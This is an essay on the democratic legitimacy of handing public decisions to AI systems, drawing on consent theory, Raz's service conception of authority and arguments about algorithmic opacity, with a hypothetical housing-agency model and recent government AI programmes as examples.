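# How much the public must understand for delegation to AI to be legitimate

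## What does it mean to hand public decisions to AI, and what is there to understand?

Parliaments cannot examine every benefit claim or set every interest rate, so they delegate such decisions to officials, regulators and central banks, who usually know more about their field than the citizens they act for. Governments have now begun to pass some of this work to AI systems. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as already helping governments to allocate resources and increasingly informing the decisions of courts and bureaucracies. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk notes that officials often do not understand the systems they use, and that governments then hire experts from outside developers, often the ones who designed the tools, to interpret them. This raises the question of whether citizens can legitimately authorise such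 an administration, and what they, or someone acting for them, would have to understand first.

Suppose a city housing agency receives 20,000 applications a year and has money for 6,000. The law promises support to households "in urgent need" and leaves the agency to decide which households qualify. The agency buys a machine-learning model that estimates from an application how likely the household is to become homeless within a year. The software company that sold the model trained it on ten years of case files and records of which applicants later lost their homes. Households that score 70 or more out of 100 get help with the rent. A mother of two with an eviction notice scores 64 and is refused. Neither the caseworker named on the refusal letter nor the head of the agency can tell her what would have raised her score to 70.

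### Advising and deciding

How much power the agency has given away depends on how it uses the score. If a caseworker reads the score alongside the file and then makes up her own mind, the model advises. Strictly speaking, the agency has not delegated to the model in this case, because delegation means giving another agent the power to decide. If a refusal takes effect as soon as the model produces it, and a caseworker looks at the file only when the applicant appeals, the model decides subject to review. If no person looks at payments and refusals before or after they go out, and no office has the job of reopening them, the model decides alone.

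The line between AI advising and AI deciding is blurry in practice. A caseworker may formally be taking advice from a score, but if she has four minutes per file and must write a justification whenever she departs from the score, it is hard for her to reject it.

Political scientists call the party that delegates the "principal" and the party that acts for it the "agent". In the housing case, there is a chain of principals and agents, from voters to parliament to the agency to the model. The public act that delegates power, here the statute, is the authorisation, and the purpose and limits that come with it are the mandate. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) shows that German constitutional law sets strict requirements for this chain. Any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit delegation in a statute, and the officials who carry it out must owe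 their posts to a government that came into office through Parliament. Private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated power, but the exception needs its own justification, such as superior expertise.

### How far governments have gone

In the familiar case, an AI tool advises the people who make the decision. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model calculates a risk score for each child reported to the child welfare service, using records from courts, jails, homelessness services and several other agencies. Call staff combine the score with their own judgement when they decide whether to send an investigator. Their judgement may matter a good deal. Pamuk cites research arguing that the tool's predictions contained racial disparities, and that these shrank in practice only because the staff mistrusted its recommendations.

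The US visa policy "Catch and Revoke", which Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025, is harder to classify. As Pamuk describes it, an AI tool searches foreign students' social media posts for signs that they support Hamas or another group on the US terrorist list, and students whose posts show such signs lose their visas. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It first cited the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 to explain the revocations, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check, without specifics. It showed students no evidence and gave them no grounds. It also did not explain how it was using AI, so an outsider cannot tell whether an official weighs each flagged post, which would make the tool's output advice, or just signs off a list, which would be very close to letting the tool decide.

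Other governments have publicized AI's role in the state more. Albania has an AI "minister", Diella. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Diella began as a chatbot, built by the national information society agency with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and later received ministerial rank. Its task was to fight corruption in public procurement. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, one year on, investigators were looking into the agency that developed it over an alleged bid-rigging scheme.

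Diella so far does much less than its title suggests. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set autumn 2027 as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency. When Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the new purchasing model in a speech that November, work on the electronic system behind it was only about to start, and decision-making was to remain human, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Yet in the same speech Rama said Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. It is hard to say what kind of decision that would leave to humans, and much will depend on how often officials depart from what the system proposes.

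In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a much larger plan, promising to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister said in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

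The first four agents have more modest tasks. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one supports procurement teams, one helps verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff and one manages IT services. On that description, none of them decides a citizen's case alone. The slogan had also changed by August, when ANI (2026), in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, quoted the official Huda Al Hashimi as saying "Human leads, AI enables". The plan has continued, and in late November the cabinet approved a strategy that aims to train 80,000 federal employees in AI and cut the time that government operations take by at least half, as Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*.

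The emirate of Abu Dhabi has a separate scheme with OpenAI to make government rules machine-readable, starting with food imports. AI assists with the regulatory checks and officials keep the final decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes the AI as checking routine cases and returning "decisions linked to exact clauses". Both descriptions can be true if an official approves what the system returns. But the emirate also wants to cut processing times from days to minutes, according to Essaid's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), and officials who have to work at that pace will have little time to disagree with the system.

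It can be hard for citizens to find out even whether a machine has the power to decide. An Albanian might reasonably believe that an AI minister already awards contracts. A foreign student in the United States might have lost a visa because of an AI tool without ever learning that one was used.

### Legitimacy, and belief in it

Legitimacy is an institution's moral right to make binding decisions. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the institution has this right, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments. An institution can have either one without the other. The housing agency might win wide approval because nobody has noticed that its model treats one group of tenants unfairly, or it might run a faultless system that the city's residents hate.

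Engel also distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive legitimacy, and takes a second distinction, between input and output legitimacy, from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. A government has input legitimacy when its power comes from the supreme authority, which in a democracy is the electorate. It has output legitimacy when it solves the problems people want solved. Scharpf's distinction proved useful for the European Union, whose link to voters is partly indirect but whose defenders could point to achievements such as the common market. Later writers added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the procedure between input and output.

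Engel uses input and output to describe what makes people accept a government. Each is also a reason why a government might deserve acceptance, and this second sense is the one that matters for the right to decide. In the housing case, a defender of the model could appeal to output if fewer families end up on the street than when caseworkers chose. A critic could appeal to input and object that no one voted for the model.

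People's own attitudes do not separate having a say from getting good results so neatly. Engel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay a little to move from a regime in which chance picked the recipient to one in which their votes counted. The more influence they had, the more they would pay for it, and the more faithfully they paid the tax. Engel concludes that they valued this input legitimacy mostly as a way to get the result they liked, since most of them believed, correctly, that the others would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. This is evidence only about perceived legitimacy, not about whether the participants would have been right to accept a tax over which they had no say.

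### Three sources of opacity

A decision process is opaque when people cannot follow it. In a 2016 article on machine learning, the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which can all be present in the same system. The first is deliberate secrecy. The software company may refuse to disclose the housing model because competitors would copy it, or the agency may worry that applicants would learn to game the score. The second is lack of training. Most tenants and caseworkers could not read the code even if the company published it. The third is complexity that even experts cannot follow. A machine-learning model has a very large number of numerical settings, or parameters, which training adjusts together, and no single parameter corresponds to a reason that a person would recognise. Pamuk refers to thousands to millions of parameters, and large language models have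 billions. Even an engineer with full access and plenty of time cannot read through them and find an argument for the model's decision.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy but does little else. Allegheny County published much of its data, explained its method, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the screening centre at work. Pamuk grants that this openness is rare and commendable. But the material takes technical knowledge to use, so the people who studied the tool were academics, and they disagree about it. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias, and other researchers argue that it discriminates against the poor.

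Pamuk also takes up the point from legal scholarship on algorithms that an explanation can be clear and still make no sense. Suppose the agency tells the mother of two that she lost points for having a prepaid phone. She understands the explanation and could act on it by signing a phone contract. But she cannot see why a prepaid phone should count against a family with an eviction notice, and the agency may not know either, because the model relies only on a pattern in old files.

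### What to understand, and who should understand it

"The public must understand" leaves out both an object and, despite appearances, a subject. The object can be any of five things.

| What people understand | What that means in the housing case |
|---|---|
| That a delegation has taken place | A model, and not a caseworker, settles who gets support |
| The mandate | The model is there to find households likely to lose their home within a year, and the cut-off is 70 because the money runs out there |
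| The safeguards, and how to revoke the power | Which office hears appeals, who audits the refusals, and whether the agency still has enough trained caseworkers to switch the model off |
| The reasons for one decision | Why this mother's application came to 64 |
| The inner workings | How the model turns an application into a number |

Understanding the act of delegation means knowing that it has happened, what the mandate is and what safeguards exist. Understanding the decisions made under it means knowing the reasons for a refusal and how the model works. A person can have one kind of understanding without the other. The member of parliament who drafted the housing law may know what the model is for but be unable to explain a constituent's letter of refusal. The constituent may get a full list of reasons and never learn that a model produced them. Theories that base legitimacy on consent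 apply primarily to the act of delegation. The publicity requirement, which holds that people subject to power must be able to know and assess its grounds, may also apply to each decision.

Pamuk uses a slightly different division, with five aspects of a decision that a government could justify: the outcome in the individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, how and how well its makers trained it to do that, and its effects on society. The table has no separate row for effects on society, which bear mainly on whether the mandate is a good one. If the housing model moves money from single men to large families, people should know that before they endorse its purpose.

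The requirement also depends on who must understand. The most demanding version includes every citizen. A weaker version is that any citizen who makes the effort can understand, so the information must be accessible to someone willing to spend some evenings on it. Elected representatives could instead understand on citizens' behalf, as they do with most legislation. So could a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. Another option is to rely on specialists, such as auditors with access to the code and the data.

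Two councillors in the housing city might both insist that the public must understand the model but mean different things. One wants every resident to know that a model makes the decisions, which a notice at the top of each letter and some coverage in the local paper would mostly achieve. The other wants every resident to understand how the model works internally, but nobody in the city, including the people who built the model, meets that standard.

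Most of the interesting positions lie between these. Representatives might take on the mandate: a committee would learn that the model predicts homelessness within a year, and could ask why that should stand for "urgent need" when the law might equally mean overcrowding or illness. An assembly of forty residents could spend a few weekends on the safeguards, hear from tenants and the company, and find out how many refusals the appeals office overturns. The applicant herself is the natural person to understand the reasons behind a single decision, since she has a strong motive to make the effort, and the other 19,999 applicants don't need to read her file. If specialists examine the workings, other residents still have to understand why they should believe the specialists.

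## Does consent count if people do not understand what they consent to?

The simplest justification for having power over someone is that they agreed to it. Medicine has the most detailed account of what agreement requires, because doctors constantly ask permission for procedures their patients cannot understand. Political philosophers have long asked whether citizens agree to their government in any comparable way, and many have concluded that most do not.

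### Informed consent in medicine

According to Eyal's *Informed Consent* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consent usually counts as informed when a person who is able to decide receives full disclosure, understands it and then agrees voluntarily. Agreement under threat is not voluntary. Full disclosure does not require every fact. The law has used three standards for what doctors must disclose: what doctors customarily tell patients, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values.

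Many people sign consent forms without understanding them. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials. Of them, 29% wrongly believed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, another 40% were unsure, and 64% failed to recognise that a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent requires people to understand everything that researchers have to tell them, many of these patients took part in experiments without giving valid consent, yet research went on much as before. In another study, an expert panel agreed on a list of facts that people must understand before they give samples to a biobank. When the panel learned that a third of potential participants did not understand the whole list, many of its members were unwilling to turn those people away.

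Millum and Bromwich think the panel's reluctance may have been sound, because disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Suppose a drug has three risks, and a researcher tells a volunteer about two and adds that there may be others. Her consent is valid if nobody knows about the third risk, but invalid if the researcher knows and doesn't tell her. She understands the same things in both cases, so the difference must lie in the researcher's conduct. Disclosure prevents the researcher from controlling her decision by withholding information. The volunteer needs to understand only that she is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she would be agreeing to.

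*Contentment is not consent* summarises a more demanding view, held by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, that people consent validly only if they are in a good enough position to decide, which includes understanding the risks, benefits and alternatives. A patient who shares no language with her doctor cannot give valid consent, however kind the doctor is, so the doctor has to justify the treatment openly by the patient's interests instead. Eyal argues that a doctor who has honestly explained a serious risk, and then notices that the patient has misunderstood it, should still try again. This is a difficulty for any view on which disclosure only prevents abuse. The less demanding view therefore seems right about risks that nobody knows, but it is less convincing about known risks that the patient has misunderstood.

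In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill argue that consent waives a norm that would otherwise apply. People normally must not cut each other open, but a patient who agrees to an operation waives that norm for one surgeon and one purpose. How much she needs to know depends on what she is waiving and why, so open-heart surgery requires more understanding than a pulse check, and neither requires a medical education. In the review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), Lerner welcomes the argument but complains that the book contains almost no case studies, which makes it hard to see how Manson and O'Neill would apply it.

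By applying to the housing agency for help with the rent, the mother of two gives up some privacy over her income and her phone contract. She may also give up the expectation that a caseworker will read her application. To waive these things knowingly, she has to know that a model will score her, which records it uses and what happens if she scores low, but she does not need to know how the model combines its parameters.

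In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill points out that people consent to an action under a description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to whatever the description implies. In the scandal at Alder Hey, an English hospital, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies but objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right, even though organs consist of tissue. Likewise, a resident who supports "using AI to find the families most at risk" has not thereby agreed to a rule that counts prepaid phones against applicants.

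Longer consent forms are a poor solution, because descriptions can always become more detailed and long forms overwhelm the people who have to read them. O'Neill would rather give patients what amounts to a veto: a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent. The first two let patients check that nobody is deceiving them, and the last lets them check that nobody is coercing them.

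This is hard to apply directly to government. O'Neill notes that individual consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because a city cannot adjust the purity of its water to each resident's wishes. The housing cut-off has the same problem, because if the agency used the model for applicants who like it and caseworkers for the rest, two similar families would have different chances of help. If consent is to justify using the model, residents must either give it collectively or have already given it when they accepted the government's authority.

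### Consent to a government

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) takes the second route. Locke writes that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. Some people consent expressly, for example by swearing an oath. Everyone else, Locke argues, consents tacitly by enjoying what the government's territory offers, whether they own land there, rent a room for a week or just travel on the highway. Tacit consent therefore requires almost no understanding. On this view, a traveller who has never thought about the government has still consented to obey its laws while on the road.

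Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), objects that people can consent tacitly only if they believe they have a choice. Most people believe they were born owing allegiance to their government, so it is absurd to infer that they chose it from the fact that they stay. Most of them also could not leave. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and is said to accept the captain's authority because he does not leap into the ocean. Hume agrees that consent is a good basis for government, "the best and most sacred of any", but thinks it has very seldom existed.

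A. John Simmons made the objection more precise in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Silence can be a form of consent, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. But it counts only if people know that the situation calls for consent, have a definite period in which to object and know when it ends, and can object fairly easily and without severe consequences. Continued residence in a country meets hardly any of these conditions. Simmons concludes that few citizens, perhaps mainly naturalised ones who took an oath, have consented to their government, and that most have no general obligation to obey it. They still have moral reasons not to steal or kill that do not depend on consent.

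Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that automated decisions make consent even harder. People often do not know that an organisation is using such a system, so they cannot consent to it. Notices could solve that problem, but technical complexity is much harder to deal with, since some of the public will always be unable or unwilling to learn enough about how the systems work. Even people who understand a system perfectly may have no way to avoid it. The mother in the housing case could read a flawless explanation of the model and still have to choose between being scored and facing eviction without help. Poor people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so a standard based on consent fails most often for those who depend most on the decision. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems.

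They do not think every automated decision needs a new justification. A government that already has the right to decide who gets housing support may use that right through an automated system. But automation often gives power to someone new. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, its developer Northpointe gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial. The company that built the housing model chose to predict homelessness within a year, which influenced what "urgent need" means in practice, although no resident gave it that power.

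### What could replace actual consent

Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical consent, the agreement that people would have given under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and bargaining fairly. Doctors rely on something like it in emergencies. A patient who arrives unconscious has agreed to nothing, but Eyal suggests that talk of her "presumed consent" makes sense if it means that she would have agreed had she been able to. The doctor, rather than the patient, then has to understand the treatment and know what most patients want. In the housing case, the agency would have to know enough about the model and the city's residents to be confident that the residents would accept the model if they understood it, and an agency that has already paid for the model has a motive to reach that conclusion. Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection in the 1970s, that a hypothetical contract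 is no contract at all. It may reveal good reasons for an arrangement, but then the arrangement is justified by those reasons rather than by anyone's agreement.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a government based on hypothetical consent. An AI system called Landru gathers the views of the whole population and drafts laws that people generally agree are far better than those of politicians. Politicians begin to copy its proposals. When a politician departs from its advice and things go badly, the public is outraged and votes in a referendum to hand all policy decisions to Landru. Slater stipulates that the laws are good and are the ones people would favour if they had unlimited time and information.

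Slater argues that authorisation is still missing. An assistant who orders new furniture without being asked wrongs his employer, even if she would have asked for the same furniture a week later. A community that values its autonomy wants to be responsible for the shape of its common life, and it cannot be responsible for decisions it had no part in making. Slater concludes that authorisation has to be regular, because autonomy depends on how a life goes over a long period, and a single vote cannot secure that. It also has to be informed, because people who know nothing about a policy or the reasons for it cannot properly be liable for its consequences. If Landru is a black box, the public cannot authorise its decisions. Landru would have to give explanations that at least some people can understand and pass on to others.

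Slater wants citizens to know why a policy is better than its alternatives, and concludes that they need AI that explains how it reached its result. This last step is questionable, because people can know why a policy is better without knowing how the AI arrived at it. Members of parliament can assess a bill that raises the housing budget by asking who would pay and who would benefit, and they hardly need to know how the official who drafted it reasoned. If Landru's bills came with arguments that people could check for themselves, the public could authorise them even though nobody understood the machine. A score of 64 is harder to assess this way, because the agency has no argument for it apart from the model. Slater's requirement is therefore more plausible for individual decisions that rest on the model alone than for the legislation he has in mind.

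Stone and Mittelstadt reject consent for most important uses and, like others, cautiously favour democratic authorisation. They find that public reason, the demand to justify power on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept, has too little content to settle most detailed choices about these systems. On their account, people can object when some citizens rule over others, and a democratic procedure answers that objection to the extent that it gives everyone equal influence. In a representative system, this means free elections, clear proposals from the candidates, voters with enough information to judge them, and ways to contest decisions afterwards. Citizens do not have to decide technical questions. Parliaments authorise insurance companies by setting capital requirements and banning discrimination, and leave the companies to calculate each premium. They could authorise automated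 systems in the same way.

On this view, voters have to understand the mandate and the limits of the power they are handing over, which is far less than Slater asks for. But a majority vote does not amount to consent by each person. Most of the city's voters will never apply for help with their rent, so they could authorise a model that treats applicants badly without being harmed themselves. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that people do not have equal influence in real democracies, and infer that legitimacy comes in degrees. That seems right, and it means that a vote for the housing model would confer less legitimacy if the people the model scores had little say in the decision.

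### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account of authority requires neither consent nor a vote. His "service conception", from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. A directive should therefore be based on the reasons that apply to its subjects, and should then replace some of those reasons when they decide what to do. For example, someone who asks an arbitrator to settle a dispute defeats the purpose of arbitration if they then treat the ruling as just one more argument to weigh.

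The core of the account is the normal justification thesis. Showing that a party has authority over a person normally requires showing that she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she accepts the party's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if she tries to follow those reasons directly. Raz later added the condition that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. Under the thesis, authority can vary by person and by subject. A government might have authority over most people on the safety of medicines, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its officials.

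In the housing agency, the thesis applies most naturally to the caseworkers, who have a duty to direct money to households in urgent need. If they find those households more reliably by following the score than by reading the files themselves, then under the thesis they have a reason to treat the score as binding. They can benefit from the score without understanding how the model produced it, and a caseworker who checked every score against her own judgement would lose most of the benefit. This is the most permissive account so far, since it allows individual decisions to be completely opaque as long as following them works.

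Under the normal justification thesis alone, an authority can be legitimate without anyone knowing that people would act better by following it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz argues that its legitimacy must also be knowable to its subjects, because people can reliably benefit from an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about who has it. Someone who obeys a good adviser by luck could as easily have obeyed a bad one. Legitimacy can be knowable without every caseworker investigating the model, but caseworkers must be able to get evidence of how well it performs compared with those it would replace.

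This means that an opaque system has to be justified by its track record rather than by explanations. The agency could compare how often families lost their homes after the model refused them and after a caseworker did, provided that the families were similar enough. That comparison cannot settle whether homelessness within a year is the right measure of urgent need. A resident who thinks that overcrowding or illness should also count disagrees with the agency about which reasons apply, and even a perfect record of predicting homelessness would not resolve that disagreement. The normal justification thesis can be applied to the model only after someone has settled which reasons apply.

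Critics also deny that making better decisions ever gives someone the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a brilliant investor with a reckless friend. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but this does not entitle him to take it over. Raz's later condition offers a reply, since managing their own money may be something people should do for themselves even if they do it badly. Public housing money is different because somebody has to allocate it on behalf of everyone, but superior performance does not explain why this agency or this company should do it. Raz's thesis better explains why caseworkers should follow a good model than why the city had the right to give the model the power to decide.

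### Consent that cannot be taken back

The referendum on Landru also differs from an ordinary vote in that the citizens give up the means to change their minds. John Stuart Mill considered the individual version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society should generally let people make their own choices, including bad ones, out of respect for their liberty. Yet he thought that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should be void, because the reason for respecting the man's choice is his freedom, and he would be giving up all future use of it. Mill's argument applies even if the seller knows exactly what slavery involves and has good reasons for wanting the money.

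Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) makes a similar argument about a whole people. Rousseau holds that a people can hand its power to someone else, but not its will. It may say that it now wants what a certain ruler wants, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because a will cannot bind itself for the future. A people that simply promises to obey stops being a people and acquires a master. Rousseau adds that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. A government, by contrast, may hold executive power as an officer of the people, who can limit, change or take back that power. In these terms, the housing model could be a legitimate officer, while Landru would be a master once it had replaced every elected politician for good.

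Locke is not entirely consistent about whether people can withdraw their consent. He thought that a person who expressly joins a commonwealth is bound to it permanently, but he also treated the government as a trustee whose power the people may take back if it abuses their trust. Existing practice often protects the ability to change one's mind. Eyal points out that democracies let people delegate many decisions to representatives but not sign away their right to vote, and that volunteers in medical research may leave a trial at any time, whatever they signed at the start. This protection is not universal, since someone who sells a car cannot demand it back after changing their mind, and a voter cannot withdraw a ballot. But the seller has lost only a car, and the voter can vote again at the next election.

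These arguments support giving more weight to revocability, the practical ability to take back a delegated power, than to understanding at the outset. Nobody can foresee everything a complex system will do, so even careful voters authorise it partly in ignorance. If they can revoke the power, they can correct a mistake once its effects become visible. Refusing also takes less understanding than consenting. *Contentment is not consent* notes that, on Dougherty's account, an objection has moral force even when the objector could not have given valid consent. A patient who has misunderstood an operation can still refuse it. Residents who could never have assessed the housing model in advance may still be able to see that families with eviction notices are being turned away, and to vote for a council that will stop using the model.

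The power to withdraw consent can only partly substitute for understanding. O'Neill concedes that a patient cannot have her appendix put back, and a family that loses its home in the model's first winter gains little if the city abandons the model in the second. When a system can do irreversible harm, people need to know more before they consent to its use. They must also be able to withdraw consent in practice, which for AI depends on such things as whether the agency still employs people who can do the work. Residents will use this power only if they find out that something is wrong, so they need to know that a model is making the decisions and how many of the families it refuses later lose their homes.

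## Must the governed be able to follow the reasons for a decision?

A council elected on a promise to use the housing model would have a mandate for it. The mother whose application scored 64 could still say that nobody has told her why she was refused. A court that sends someone to prison has to explain why, and many philosophers think that anyone who exercises public power owes people a similar explanation. If they are right, a model that nobody can follow could not make legitimate decisions, no matter how many people voted for it or how well it predicted.

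### The argument from opacity

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gave this worry its best-known form. An algocracy is a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. Danaher is not talking about machines that seize power, and sets aside the more familiar complaint that governments gather personal data in secret. His concern is that people cannot understand the basis of the decisions. In outline, the argument is:

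1. Public decisions are coercive, so the procedures that produce them have to be legitimate.
2. A procedure is legitimate only if the people it affects can understand it and take part in it.
3. Many algorithmic systems rely on factors that are too complex for humans to understand.
4. People cannot understand or meaningfully take part in a procedure that depends on such a system.
5. Governments that rely on these systems therefore undermine the legitimacy of their decisions.

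Danaher's own view is less strict than the second premise. He thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results, so an opaque system might lose legitimacy through its procedures but gain it through its results. He sees a threat because results count, and he models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at finding them, it seems that those people should rule. The same reasoning supports giving power to a model that predicts homelessness better than caseworkers, and it gets stronger as the model improves. Keeping a caseworker in the process may not help much, because someone who cannot interpret a score is poorly equipped to second-guess it.

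A critic replied in 2022 that a lack of understanding gives a reason to doubt a decision's legitimacy, but one that a government may be able to outweigh. The critic agrees that publishing the code would not be enough, since learning to read it takes time and money, and the people whom governments score most often tend to have little of either. But the alternative to an opaque model is a human official, who may be biased and unable to give her real reasons. If auditors found that a judge decided more accurately with an adviser who never explained herself, most people would want the judge to listen to the adviser. Voters also know little about how their government makes decisions now, because a single vote is so unlikely to matter that learning isn't worth the effort. On this view, they would lose little if a model made the decisions instead.

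What people can find out about a decision may matter more than what they actually know. Most residents have never read a caseworker's reasons for refusing an application, but the reasons are in a file, where the applicant, her lawyer or a journalist can find and challenge them. Residents who never read the file benefit too, because caseworkers know that someone might. If the file contains only a score, there is much less to challenge.

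### What people must be able to find out

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) builds a standard on this idea. Under its publicity requirement, any "reasonably competent" member of the political community must be able to tell whether those in power exercise it "legitimately and with proper authority". Lazar uses "legitimately" narrowly, to mean that those in power keep within their limits, follow fair procedures and answer for what they do. They have proper authority if they are the right people to hold the power, which for Lazar means that the public has authorised them. The moral right to make binding decisions normally requires both.

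The governed must be able to follow the reasons for a decision, but the requirement can be met even if nobody has looked at them. The government doesn't have to tailor its explanations to people who make no effort. It owes explanations mainly to the community in whose name it acts, and secondarily to the person it has refused. Lazar also thinks a government can meet the requirement by explaining a decision system as a whole, without explaining each decision. If openness would defeat the purpose, as with military uses of AI, officials can explain themselves to elected representatives in private.

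Lazar argues that the public cannot hold anyone to limits if it cannot tell whether they have been exceeded. He also argues that people who cannot tell whether officials are treating them as equals do not stand in an equal relationship with them, even if the officials are scrupulous. He imagines a town whose computer picks 1,000 residents at random to serve as litter constables, notifies them privately and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, neither of them can establish that the order has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority.

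The constables could solve their problem with a badge and a public register, so the example supports requiring only a record that traces the refusal letter through the agency and the software company to the statute, not a full account of how a model works. A further argument from Lazar supports requiring more understanding of the model itself. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope, even if she does well, is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices for reasons she understands. Similarly, a community governs itself less fully if it relies on a process it cannot understand. But this is a matter of degree, as Lazar says, and all communities rely on some things they do not understand.

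Lazar wants to know which rule a system applies, what data it uses, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the result, and which people made the choices behind it. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent debt notices to people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It assumed that they earned their income evenly over the year, which was false for many people with seasonal or insecure jobs. The important explanation was of this rule, and people could follow it without understanding machine learning.

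One objection is that people often prefer accuracy to explanation. A patient choosing between a treatment that doctors understand and one that works better for unknown reasons would probably take the second. Lazar answers that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests are close to their own. The housing agency's model is harder to test, since families that receive help may keep their homes because of that help. The agency's interests also differ from each applicant's because its budget is fixed. The agency could still publish the kind of track record that Raz's account calls for, at least for the families it refused.

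### Reasons that fit the case

Lazar's requirement mainly protects the public that grants the power. Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, whose work Abiri (2026) draws on in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, are more concerned with the people subject to it. They distinguish transparency from publicity. Citizens need transparency as makers of the law, because they cannot vote or campaign sensibly without knowing what the government is doing. They also need publicity as subjects of the law, because officials make decisions about them. Publicity requires officials to give reasons that connect a decision to the law and the facts of the case, and to make those reasons accessible to the person affected and others with a stake. An agency gets its authority from the legislature, and people cannot check that it is doing what the legislature decided unless they can see how it applied the statute to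 the case.

They hold that machine learning tends to fail on both counts. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speeding, but not because she drives a type of car popular with people who speed. A score of 64 looks more like the second kind of reason, since it depends on how closely an application resembles those of households that kept their homes. Even if resemblance were an acceptable reason, neither the applicant nor the agency could find out what it consisted of.

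The comparison with speeding works best for punishment, which is about what a person has done. The housing law is partly about what will happen to a family, and nobody can predict that without generalising from other families. A caseworker who gives priority to people with eviction notices also generalises, but the mother can understand that generalisation and argue about whether it fits her, for example by explaining that she has no relatives who could take her in. The demand for accessible reasons is therefore stronger than the objection to statistical ones. Beckman and colleagues would still accept an opaque machine-learning step if the government gave public reasons for introducing it, and if the bodies that hear appeals did not use such systems themselves.

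Abiri calls opacity "a legitimacy defect" even when decisions are accurate, but the claim is about perceived legitimacy, the sociological sense of the word. People who cannot see the reasons for a correct decision tend to regard it as arbitrary. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. That finding gives a government that wants cooperation a good reason to explain its decisions, but it does not show that opaque decisions wrong anybody.

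Abiri also cites researchers in China who found that putting a policy into legal form raised its perceived legitimacy, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, and even when the policy was censorship of online speech. Explanations could likewise make people content with a power that nobody should have, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing" and warns against. Abiri does not require an explanation of every output. A government could publish stable principles about what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons when much is at stake, and give people a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered.

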